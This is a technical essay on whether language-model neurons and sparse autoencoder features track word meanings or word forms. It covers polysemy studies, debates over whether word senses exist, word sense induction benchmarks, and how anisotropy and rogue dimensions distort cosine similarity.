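A neuron that is active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may encode two unrelated concepts, or it may just respond to the word "bank". The Madrid neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is similarly ambiguous, because the city and Atlético de Madrid share a word. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. They often attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the separate concepts, but a neuron that responds only to a spelling contains no separate concepts to recover.

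### Separating the word from its meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences to test whether a shared word or a shared meaning raises neuron overlap more. They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled words with their WordNet senses. For each word they chose two clearly different senses, taking WordNet's sense divisions as given. They recorded the activations of each layer's MLP neurons at the word's last token and measured overlap mainly by cosine similarity. The table shows their four kinds of sentence pair, with invented overlap values.

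| Pair | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | "bank" in two texts about loans | 0.80 |
| Same word, different meaning | "bank" in a text about loans and one about rivers | 0.60 |
| Different word, same meaning | "bank" and "lender" in texts about loans | 0.45 |
| Different word, different meaning | "bank" and "violin" | 0.30 |

Their lexical contribution ratio divides the gap between the two middle rows by the gap between the top and bottom rows:

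$$R=\frac{0.60-0.45}{0.80-0.30}=0.30$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word raises overlap more than sharing a meaning does. In this example, sharing a word adds 0.30 when the meanings differ and 0.35 when they match, an average of 0.325. Sharing a meaning adds 0.15 when the words differ and 0.20 when they match, an average of 0.175. The word therefore accounts for 0.325 of the total range of 0.50, which is 65%, not the 30% that a ratio of 0.30 might suggest. In general, the word's share is $(1+R)/2$, so a ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally.

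### The ratio in nine models

In all nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama-2-70B (70 billion), the same word with different meanings gave more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. In ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, the ratio rose again in the later layers.

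| Model | First layer | Lowest | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The choice of synonyms probably pushes these ratios up, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which would lower their overlap. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in SemCor.

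Much of the effect probably comes from the starting vectors, which are the same for every use of a word. Their ratio in GPT-2 is 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the ratio is slightly higher after the first layer, and conclude that the model does more than pass on the similarity of its starting vectors. But in GPT-2 the ratio rises only from 0.71 to 0.74, and it is below 0.71 in every later layer. This looks more like a similarity that starts high and shrinks as the model adds context.

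Most polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 kept that label when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, so the results don't imply that most are word detectors. Only 6.5% lost the label in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa describe this correction as conservative. About 57% of pairs of inputs that activated the same polysemantic neuron shared a word, but the dataset consisted entirely of ambiguous words.

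### Do sparse autoencoders separate the senses?

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested published sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They counted a feature as failing to separate a word's two senses if it was active for both senses and its average activations for them differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of active features failed. In GPT-2's first layer, a word activated about 34 features on average, and about 10 of them failed. An autoencoder with four times as many features had similar failure rates. Both models are small and old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

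A feature can fail to distinguish a word's senses without encoding its spelling, although Ait Hou and Hwa tend to treat the two as equivalent. Their main example is a GPT-2 feature that responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". These words share no spelling. The feature was also active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may track something more general, such as grammar or position in the text. To show that a feature encodes the form "bank", a researcher would also have to check that it is inactive for other words.

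Researchers checked whether GPT-2's neurons distinguish a word's senses. They looked for neurons that responded to one word more than to others, and did so consistently across its uses. About 67% of these neurons failed to separate the word's senses, and only 0.1% separated them strongly. The search didn't use sense labels, but requiring a consistent response already favours neurons that respond similarly to all of a word's senses.

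Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a simpler test. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences, which should ideally happen only when the meanings match. The table shows how often the most active feature was the same in three published autoencoders.

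| Model | Meanings match | Meanings differ | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, the most active feature hardly depended on the word's meaning. Other features may still separate the senses, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active one may reflect something unrelated to meaning. This could explain why their results look worse than Ait Hou and Hwa's, who counted all the active features and found that most did not fail.

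The two studies also seem to disagree about whether more features help. When Minegishi and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2, accuracy rose from 60% with 8 features per dimension of the hidden state to 67% with 64, then levelled off. The GPT-2 autoencoders that Ait Hou and Hwa compared have about 43 and 171 features per dimension, so most of the range between them is past the point where extra features stopped helping.

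Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that attention helps to distinguish meanings, because autoencoders trained on attention output more often had different top features when the meanings differed. However, those autoencoders also had the same top feature less often when the meanings matched. An autoencoder that activated features at random would almost always have different top features, so part of the apparent separation may come from less stable features.

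### Four uses of "bank"

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, followed the word "bank" through the layers. They used independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that looks for directions along which the hidden states are far from a bell curve, often because a few tokens have extreme values. Each direction is called a component, and they labelled components by hand after looking at the highest-scoring texts. They then wrote a paragraph that used the word four times and listed the five strongest components each time. The table gives some of these for layer 10 of GPT-2 Small.

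| Text just before "bank" | Meaning | Labels of strong components |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya stopped at the" | Financial | Department, investment |
| "sitting on the grassy" | River | Crouching or sitting, body movement |
| "first a" | Financial | Department, investment |
| "then a" | River | Department, investment |

All four uses of "bank" start with the same components, such as "Bank, Mortgage" and "Letter B". By layer 10, the first river use looks quite different from the financial ones, but the second does not. The second river use comes just after a mention of a bank with "counters, accounts, and vaults", and the words that identify it as a riverbank ("of earth holding the river in place") come after it, so GPT-2 cannot use them.

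A third possible explanation for the overlap between the last two uses, besides superposition and spelling, is therefore that the model doesn't yet have the information it needs. The same applies to any SemCor sentence in which the clue follows the word, so missing context probably accounts for some of the overlap that Ait Hou and Hwa attribute to word form. BERT, which can use later words, has a lower minimum ratio than GPT-2 (0.21 compared with 0.29), although the two models also differ in other ways.

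Spelling information can also persist into late layers. In Qwen 3.5 2B, a much newer model, "Letter B" was still among the five strongest components at layer 21 for three of the four uses. This result comes from only one paragraph, and Liu and Han treat their labels as working hypotheses.

### Is word-form information useful to a model?

Ait Hou and Hwa tested the effect of removing word-form information. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for a synonym from those for the word, and found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions, or less than 1% of the total, lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. Some drop was to be expected, because removing the directions that separate words from their synonyms should make synonyms look more alike. Their account of the drop is also inconsistent, because they report that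 same-word overlap rose and synonym overlap fell, which would have widened the gap.

The practical gains were small. A classifier that used all of GPT-2's neurons in a layer identified the senses of 20 ambiguous nouns with 88.3% accuracy. Using only the quarter of neurons that best separated the senses raised accuracy to 89.8%. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to change the model's predictions for one sense of a word without affecting the other, using Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME. Limiting the edit to neurons that separate the senses raised a measure of selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540.

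One reply is that a model needs to represent the word before it can work out what the word means. Ait Hou and Hwa agree that many of these neurons probably do this. They object only to counting these neurons as evidence of superposition.

Models also need exact word forms for some tasks. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified two kinds of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, in Llama-2-7B. Some copy one token at a time, and others copy whole words by meaning. Switching off the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense text, but it could still translate words. With 32 of these heads off, it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. Switching off the word-copying heads harmed translation but not copying.

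This is evidence that the model uses information about word form, but not that the neurons in Ait Hou and Hwa's study supply that information. When they disabled neurons that fail to separate senses, GPT-2's predictions changed little, but they measured those predictions in ordinary sentences and did not test exact copying.

### When does a feature deserve a concept's name?

A feature that responds to the word "bank" can be useful, but "financial institutions" would be the wrong label for it. Automatic labelling does not reliably prevent such mistakes. A language model describes a feature from examples, and the description is scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which can't have learned any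 concepts from text. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Such features are common in trained models too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the features it examined could each be activated by a single token.

Newer models have similar problems. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, mainly in Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They inserted a few of each feature's associated tokens into unrelated text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features, although the effect was large for only 23% to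 66%. They then used another language model to examine 248 of the remaining features. For every one, the language model found text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested a random sample of 1,000 features from Qwen3.5-9B. A feature passed if most of its strongest examples shared a meaning or function that no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed, but some of the rest may be rarely or never active rather than tied to word forms. Training the autoencoder on averages over 32 to 512 tokens raised the pass rate to 34.8%. These features may better identify a passage's topic, but an average over a whole passage can't show which Georgia a particular mention refers to.

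The four kinds of pair from Ait Hou and Hwa's study could provide a more direct check on features that seem to represent entities. The table shows what to expect at the final word of each sentence if a feature represents the country Georgia, and what to expect if it represents only the word "Georgia". Sakartvelo is the country's name in Georgian.

| Sentence | Feature for the country | Feature for the word |
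|---|---|---|
| "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" | Active | Active |
| "Atlanta is the capital of Georgia" | Inactive | Active |
| "Tbilisi is the capital of Sakartvelo" | Active | Inactive |
| "Yerevan is the capital of Armenia" | Inactive | Inactive |

As before, the clue has to precede the name. Each row also needs many different sentences, because a feature that responds to any text about Tbilisi would pass with only these four sentences. A feature that is active in the first two rows should have the label "the word Georgia", since the label "the country Georgia" could lead to false alarms if someone used the feature for monitoring. A feature that is active only in the first row separates the two Georgias but would miss the country under its other name.

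## Do words have fixed meanings for the vectors to match?

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether neurons separate the senses that WordNet lists for a word. If WordNet's distinction between two senses is arbitrary, a neuron's failure to separate them isn't an error. The same problem affects any attempt to match vectors to a list of meanings, so it matters whether words have fixed meanings. Philosophers, psychologists and dictionary editors disagreed about this long before large language models existed.

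### The case for stable meanings

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended stable meanings while arguing that neural networks are the wrong model of human thought. They observed that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of the two. They explained this by saying that both sentences have the same parts, and that each part contributes about the same meaning to both. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help with "kicked the bucket".

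Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that nobody knows exactly how closely natural languages follow this principle, but they suspect that people overestimate the effects of context. They argue that "chicken" has two meanings, an animal and a food, and that context selects the first in "feed the chicken" and the second in "chicken to eat". If the words "feed the" could create an animal meaning, people would also say "feed the pork". They give "good" one meaning, roughly "answering to the relevant interest", and explain its apparent change between "good book" and "good rest" by the different interests the nouns supply.

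If they are right, each word has a limited list of meanings that a researcher could try to match, but each meaning need not have a single vector. Language models can process both sentences about John, although their vectors for "girl" differ between the two. The word's stable contribution could be one part of each vector, or later layers could extract the same information from different vectors. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes how some supporters of neural networks, such as Paul Smolensky, tried to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn by designing networks that represent sentence structure.

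### The case against

In *I don't believe in word senses*, Kilgarriff (1997) looks at how dictionary editors work. An editor collects examples of a word from a large body of text, sorts them into groups, works out what each group has in common and then writes a definition. A sense is therefore an abstraction from a group of examples. How finely the editor divides the examples depends on the dictionary's purpose. Kilgarriff concludes that word senses do not exist without some such purpose.

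One of his examples is "handbag", which has a single sense in the dictionary he quotes. Of 715 examples in the British National Corpus, a couple of dozen stretch that definition or fall outside it. In one, a football manager calls a scuffle "handbags at 10 paces", although nobody had a handbag. Readers can work out the meaning from what they know about duels and jokes in which handbags are weapons, but "briefcases at ten paces" would not mean the same thing. An editor gives such a use its own sense only if it is common enough and hard enough to predict from the word's other senses. Dictionaries set these thresholds differently, so a word has no fixed number of senses.

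Hanks, who had written and edited definitions for more than 30 years, raised the same doubt in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000). In psychology, *Situated simulation in the human conceptual system* (Barsalou, 2003) contrasted theories in which concepts are stable with theories in which they are dynamic, and reviewed evidence for a dynamic theory in which people simulate concepts in particular situations. In one of Barsalou's earlier experiments, people defined concepts such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, and their two definitions overlapped by only about 66%. This is weaker evidence for unstable concepts than it may seem, because someone with a perfectly stable concept of a bird could mention different parts of it on different days.

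A harder problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn is where to stop listing meanings. Kilgarriff discusses the sentence "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff", an example in the style of the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg. It sounds odd, as if "newspaper" had one meaning for a copy and another for the company. But a dictionary that listed every kind of thing a word could refer to in this way would never be complete. The "feed the pork" argument shows that context can't create meanings freely, but leaves open how many meanings a word has.

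Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, find problems with both kinds of theory and propose hybrids that combine separate dictionary-like entries with a continuous space of meanings.

### Where the boundaries are clear

Kilgarriff applies the philosopher W. V. Quine's slogan "No entity without identity" to word senses. A sense is then well defined only if people can tell which uses belong to it. One test for ambiguity uses sentences such as "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes". Both could have brought fish, or both weapons, but the sentence can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can describe one left hand and one right, so "hand" has a single meaning that covers both.

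The test works best where people already know the answer. It is unclear whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" could mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food. Kilgarriff found little evidence that the test settles such cases, and people's answers can vary from sentence to sentence.

| Kind of case | Two uses | Same meaning or entity? |
|---|---|---|
| Named individual | "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia", "Georgia borders Armenia" | Yes, both refer to one country |
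| Homonym | "money in the bank", "the rabbit climbed up the bank" | No |
| One meaning, different aspects | "oil his bike", "dried off her bike" | Yes |
| Related uses | "planted out three rows of beans", "cook the beans" | Dictionaries disagree |

Some names, such as "Oxford", are borderline too, but a knowledge base at least makes its distinctions explicit. We can therefore test a probe that separates the two Georgias against facts about the world, but for two senses of "beans" we can only test whether the probe agrees with a particular dictionary.

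### Can a program find the senses by itself?

If a word's vectors fell into natural groups, one for each sense, a program could find the senses without a dictionary, a task called word sense induction. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, 2026) point out that standard tests of this task contain too many ambiguous words. They built a more natural test from SemCor by choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives at random, including words with only one sense. Each part of speech has about 10,000 occurrences, split between a development set for tuning and a test set.

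Their measure, called F-B³, gives each occurrence two scores. Precision is the share of the occurrence's group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of that sense's occurrences that are in the group. The final score combines the average precision $P$ and average recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose that a word has ten uses, nine in one sense and one in another, and that a program puts them all in one group. Recall is 1, and the average precision is

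$$P=\frac{9\times 0.9+1\times 0.1}{10}=0.82$$

which gives a score of about 0.90, even though the program has made no distinctions. A program that wrongly splits ten uses of a one-sense word into two equal groups scores only 0.67. Putting every use of a word in one group is therefore hard to beat when most words have one dominant sense. Kilgarriff, in *Adam Kilgarriff structured bibliography*, notes that this is the usual pattern, and also that looking at more text keeps turning up more senses.

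The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Method | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| All uses of a word in one group | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| Every use in its own group | 24.1 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to group the uses | 64.2 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted to group the uses | 66.9 | – |
| BERT vectors, grouped automatically | 71.1 | – |
| The same, with up to 150 extra sentences per word | 73.6 | 74.0 |
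| PolyLM, which learns several sense vectors per word | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Best system using Wiktionary | 75.7 | 76.0 |

No method without a dictionary beat putting all of a word's uses in a single group overall, although grouping BERT's vectors did very slightly better for verbs, which have the most senses. The prompted models did worse than BERT, but they date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. They also had to group all of a word's uses at once, and the Llama models tended to stop doing the task properly after about 300 examples.

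The low scores could mean that the vectors don't separate the senses well, or that WordNet's divisions are partly arbitrary. The evidence suggests both. The best system used Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, to train BERT further, to supply examples that had to stay in the same group, and to set the number of groups. Taking the number of groups from Wiktionary instead of estimating it from the vectors raised the development score from 73.8 to 75.7. This fits Kilgarriff's view that the number of senses is partly an editor's choice. The vectors do contain some information about senses, since LMMS could use them to choose from WordNet's list.

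### How far does context move a word?

Even a single sense can have widely spread vectors. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, compared BERT's final-layer vectors for words with labelled senses. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 between uses of a word in the same sense, and 0.47 between randomly chosen words. Uses of "bear" in the sense of "have", as in "bear a resemblance", averaged 0.385, so their vectors were less alike than those of random words. Uses of "petitioner" averaged 0.991, but the word comes first in the sentence in all the examples they give, and they found that first words tend to have similar vectors anyway.

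Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested whether context moves all words in the same way. They used 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and about 1,000 words. For each word $w$, they compared its vector in a neutral prompt, $\tau_0$, with its vector in a prompt that frames the word, $\tau$:

$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0)$$

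Here $r$ is the word's vector and $\phi$ is its displacement. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. One of the five framed prompts was "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of" followed by the word. The other four were about the word's category, a typical situation, feelings and general knowledge.

The leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these displacements, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector captures what a context does. But this kind of analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, so these percentages apply only to how words differ from that average. They also found that a typical displacement was about 38° to 50° from the average direction, while unrelated directions would be about 90° away. Context therefore moves words in a partly shared direction, and the differences between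 words are spread over many other directions.

Some of these differences were related to the words' meanings. In the four models with detailed results, Hu and colleagues found two consistent correlations:

- **Neighbourhood density**, or how similar a word is on average to other words in Word2Vec. Words in denser neighbourhoods moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32.
- **Concreteness**, or how closely people associate a word with things they can perceive. More concrete words moved in directions closer to the average, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41.

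These correlations are modest, and the strongest, −0.41, corresponds to about 17% of the variation in the words' rankings. Hu and colleagues interpret the second correlation as showing that abstract words move in more variable directions across contexts. But their measure compares a word with other words in the same framing, so it doesn't directly show how much one word's direction varies between framings. The prompts also didn't specify which meaning of a word was intended, so a prompt about the sensory properties of "bank" could refer to a riverbank or a financial bank.

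### Are the relations more stable than the vectors?

Two models have different coordinates, so Hu and colleagues compared relations between words. They calculated how similar the words were to each other in each model and measured how well the two patterns of similarity agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7. The models' patterns were closer to each other than to Word2Vec's, and agreement dropped when the researchers scrambled the contexts.

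They also used one model to predict displacements in another. For a word $w$ that they had set aside, they calculated the cosine similarity $s_j$ between its displacement and that of every other word $w_j$ in Qwen2.5-7B. They then used these similarities to weight the other words' displacements in a second model, such as Llama-3.1-8B:

$$\hat\phi'(w)=\frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi'(w_j)}{\sum_j|s_j|}$$

The predictions matched the true displacements better than predictions with shuffled weights, which were close to chance. The models' displacements therefore share some structure.

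Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because their relations to each other stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. This would make each side of the older debate partly right. But the main comparisons are between models that received the same prompt, so they don't test whether one model keeps similar relations between words when the prompt changes, which the explanation also requires. Agreement between models could also come from training on similar text, so it doesn't show that a knowledge base would have the same relations.

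### A shared part and a specific part

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a word's vector stays the same across uses. They studied words such as "walk" that can be nouns or verbs, and nouns that can be subjects or objects. For each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$, they averaged the hidden states and split the average into four parts:

$$M[i,c]=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c)$$

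The first part, $\mu$, is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the word's own part, $\beta$ is the part shared by all words in the class, and $\gamma$ is the part specific to that word in that class. Suppose one coordinate averages 6 for "walk" as a noun, 10 for "walk" as a verb, and 2 for "talk" as either. The overall average is 5, "walk" adds 3, and being a verb adds 1. These add up to 9, so the remaining 1 of the 10 is specific to "walk" as a verb.

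In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the word itself accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between tokens. The class accounted for 1% to 3%, and the combination of word and class for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% was specific to the context. Houghton and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain both general information and information tied to particular combinations.

The word's own part looks like the stable contribution that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, but it could partly reflect the shared spelling rather than meaning, since each item is a single word form. The context-specific part also includes differences between texts other than meaning, such as the word's position.

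Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which words and classes had no special combinations. Networks with a standard nonlinear step showed a small but detectable combined part in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A vector specific to "walk" as a verb therefore does not prove that the verb has a meaning of its own.

### What should a single entry match?

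Researchers can treat an entry's counterpart as a point, a cluster, a region or a set of relations, and each choice changes what counts as a match.

| Counterpart of the entry | A mention matches if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Point | its vector is closest to the entry's vector | Context moves mentions away from the point |
| Cluster | it belongs with a group of known mentions | Someone has to decide how many groups to make |
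| Region | its vector lies inside a boundary | The boundary may have no natural place |
| Set of relations | its similarities to other items fit the entry's pattern | One vector cannot be matched on its own |

For example, suppose mentions of the country Georgia lie at (2, 0) in texts about politics and at (0, 2) in texts about wine, equally often, while every mention of the US state lies at (1, 1). The country's average is also (1, 1), so treating each entity as a point makes the two Georgias identical. Representing the country with two clusters, as Vasilyev and colleagues' linker can, would distinguish it from the state. Representing it as a region could also work, but a linear probe would fail because no straight line separates the country's mentions from the state's. An exact overlap is unlikely with thousands of dimensions, but partial overlaps would cause similar errors.

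To match by relations, a researcher would compare the mention's similarities to "Tbilisi", "Atlanta" and many other names with the corresponding pattern in the knowledge base. This doesn't require the two spaces to share coordinates. However, a knowledge base records specific relations, such as "capital of", while cosine similarity gives only one number for how alike two vectors are, so the researcher would have to decide how to turn one into the other.

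A point represents an entity adequately if the entity's mentions pass Sakata and colleagues' test, which requires each mention to be closer to its own entity's average than to any other entity's. For named entities and clear homonyms, a researcher can check this against labels that most people would accept. For "beans", the researcher first has to decide which meanings to distinguish. A study of farming might separate the plant from the food, while a recipe search might not, so a score for either is meaningful only if readers know which choice was made.

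## What happens to similarity scores when all vectors point the same way?

Researchers usually decide whether two vectors match by their cosine similarity. But in many models, even unrelated tokens have a high cosine, because all the vectors share a large component. For example, if the vector for "Georgia" were (1, 0, 3) and the vector for "violin" were (0, 1, 3), their dot product would be 9 and each would have length √10, so their cosine would be 0.9. That score would not be evidence of a related meaning, because subtracting the shared component (0, 0, 3) would leave (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.

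Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy. They often measure it as the expected cosine between two tokens $x$ and $y$ drawn at random from a corpus, using their hidden states $h$ after layer $\ell$:

$$A_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_\ell(x),h_\ell(y))\big]$$

If all the vectors have the same length $r$ and their average is $\mu$, the average cosine between randomly drawn pairs equals $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/r^2$. In the example, $\mu$ is (0, 0, 3) and the average cosine is again 9/10. If the vectors were spread perfectly evenly over all directions, the average cosine would be 0, and in 768 dimensions the cosines of individual pairs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.04.

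### Correcting for the baseline

Ethayarajh found that the cosine similarity between random words averaged roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and nearly 1 in the last layer. This changes how to interpret self-similarity, the average cosine between uses of the same word. If random words averaged 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 would suggest that context hardly matters, but if they averaged 0.99, the same score would suggest that context matters a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each word's self-similarity. By this measure, vectors depended more on context in higher layers. In GPT-2's last layer, two uses of a word were barely more alike than two random words.

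Subtraction can overcorrect, however. Suppose that the baseline $b$ comes entirely from a shared component, and that $c$ is the cosine between what remains of the two vectors. If all the vectors have the same length and the remainders are at right angles to the shared component, the raw cosine is

$$b+(1-b)c$$

Subtracting the baseline $b$ from a score of $b+(1-b)c$ leaves $(1-b)c$, which shrinks as the baseline rises. With $c=0.5$, the adjusted score is 0.40 when the baseline is 0.2 but only 0.05 when it is 0.9. Dividing the adjusted score by $1-b$ would recover 0.5 in both cases. Some of the apparent increase in context-dependence could therefore come from rising anisotropy alone.

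Ethayarajh found that a static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. This figure is the share explained by a single direction, minus the same share for random words. Without the subtraction, the average for layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 was about 30%.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with its formula, which divides the largest squared singular value of a word's vectors by the sum of all their squared singular values. ELMo's input layer gives every use of a word the same vector, so one direction should explain 100% there, but Ethayarajh reports less than 5% for every layer. The calculation may have first subtracted each word's average vector, as principal component analysis normally does. The 5% would then describe how the differences between a word's uses are spread across directions, and would not show how well the average represents the word.

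### A few dimensions can dominate the score

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) uses this decomposition to measure how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine similarity between random tokens in four 768-dimensional models.

| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from largest dimension | Share from largest three |
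|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

They call these "rogue dimensions". In XLNet's final layer, one dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08.

A large constant value would raise every cosine but have little effect on which pairs are most alike. To see whether rogue dimensions also affect the ranking of pairs, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and compared the new cosines with the old ones. With one dimension removed, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the originals in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11. The pairs with the highest original scores were therefore largely different from the pairs that are most similar across the other 767 dimensions. A single dimension also dominated Euclidean (straight-line)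 distance in XLNet, so switching to that measure did not solve the problem.

The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity is above 0.99 between tokens in first position and 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. If one text opens with "Georgia" and another with "Armenia", the vectors for the two names will probably look almost identical.

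Setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions, so the cosines in those layers mostly reflected information the models barely used. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dimensions, the average cosine similarity between random tokens fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. Uses of the same word were then clearly more similar than random words, even in the last layer of GPT-2, which reverses Ethayarajh's result. The vectors for "Georgia" may therefore be similar in every layer, although this could come from the word rather than the place it names.

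### What each correction can change

Four simple corrections don't require retraining the model:

- Centring subtracts the corpus average $\mu$ from every vector.
- Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that $z_i=(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$.
- Top-component removal centres the vectors and then deletes the directions in which they vary most. Mu and Viswanath, who proposed this in 2018, suggested deleting one direction per 100 dimensions.
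- Rank correlation replaces each number with its rank within the vector, then correlates the ranks.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that the first two numbers in a vector reflect meaning, the third is always large, and the fourth depends on the word's position in the sentence. The corpus average is (0, 0, 10, 0), and the standard deviations are 1, 1, 1 and 4. Three mentions have these vectors:

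- "Georgia", the country: (1, 1, 10, 4)
- "Sakartvelo", the same country: (1, 1, 10, −4)
- "Georgia", the US state: (−1, −1, 10, 4)

| Correction | Country and "Sakartvelo" (same entity) | Country and state (same name) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Centring | −0.78 | 0.78 |
| Standardising | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Removing the top direction | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Without any correction, all three mentions look alike. After centring, the two names of the country no longer look alike, and the two Georgias still look closer because the fourth number varies so much. Standardising reduces that number's influence and puts the pairs in the right order. Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar pattern when they compared the models' cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Centring helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot. Standardising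 was the most reliable correction and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers.

Removing the top direction works perfectly in the example only because that direction has nothing to do with meaning. If it had separated countries from US states, removing it would have hidden a real difference. The number of directions removed also matters. Removing seven left the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with poor scores. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number made a significant difference for GPT-2.

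Rank correlation needs more than four dimensions to work well. With $d$ dimensions, one that ranks highest in both vectors contributes

$$\frac{3(d-1)}{d(d+1)}$$

to the correlation, which is about 0.004 when $d=768$. No single dimension can dominate, and the method doesn't need a corpus average. It improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardising. Its drawback is that it ignores the size of differences, so random fluctuations between nearly equal numbers can change their ranks.

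These ratings are for words without context, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. A correction that improves such averages may help less with single mentions.

### Does attention cause anisotropy?

An older explanation is that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction, which could make all the vectors drift together. This should matter less in models that process characters or bytes instead of words. But in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found high average cosines in at least one layer of such models too. The models they tested were transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models. Most transformers for speech and images showed the same pattern, but most image models based on convolution, an older design, did not.

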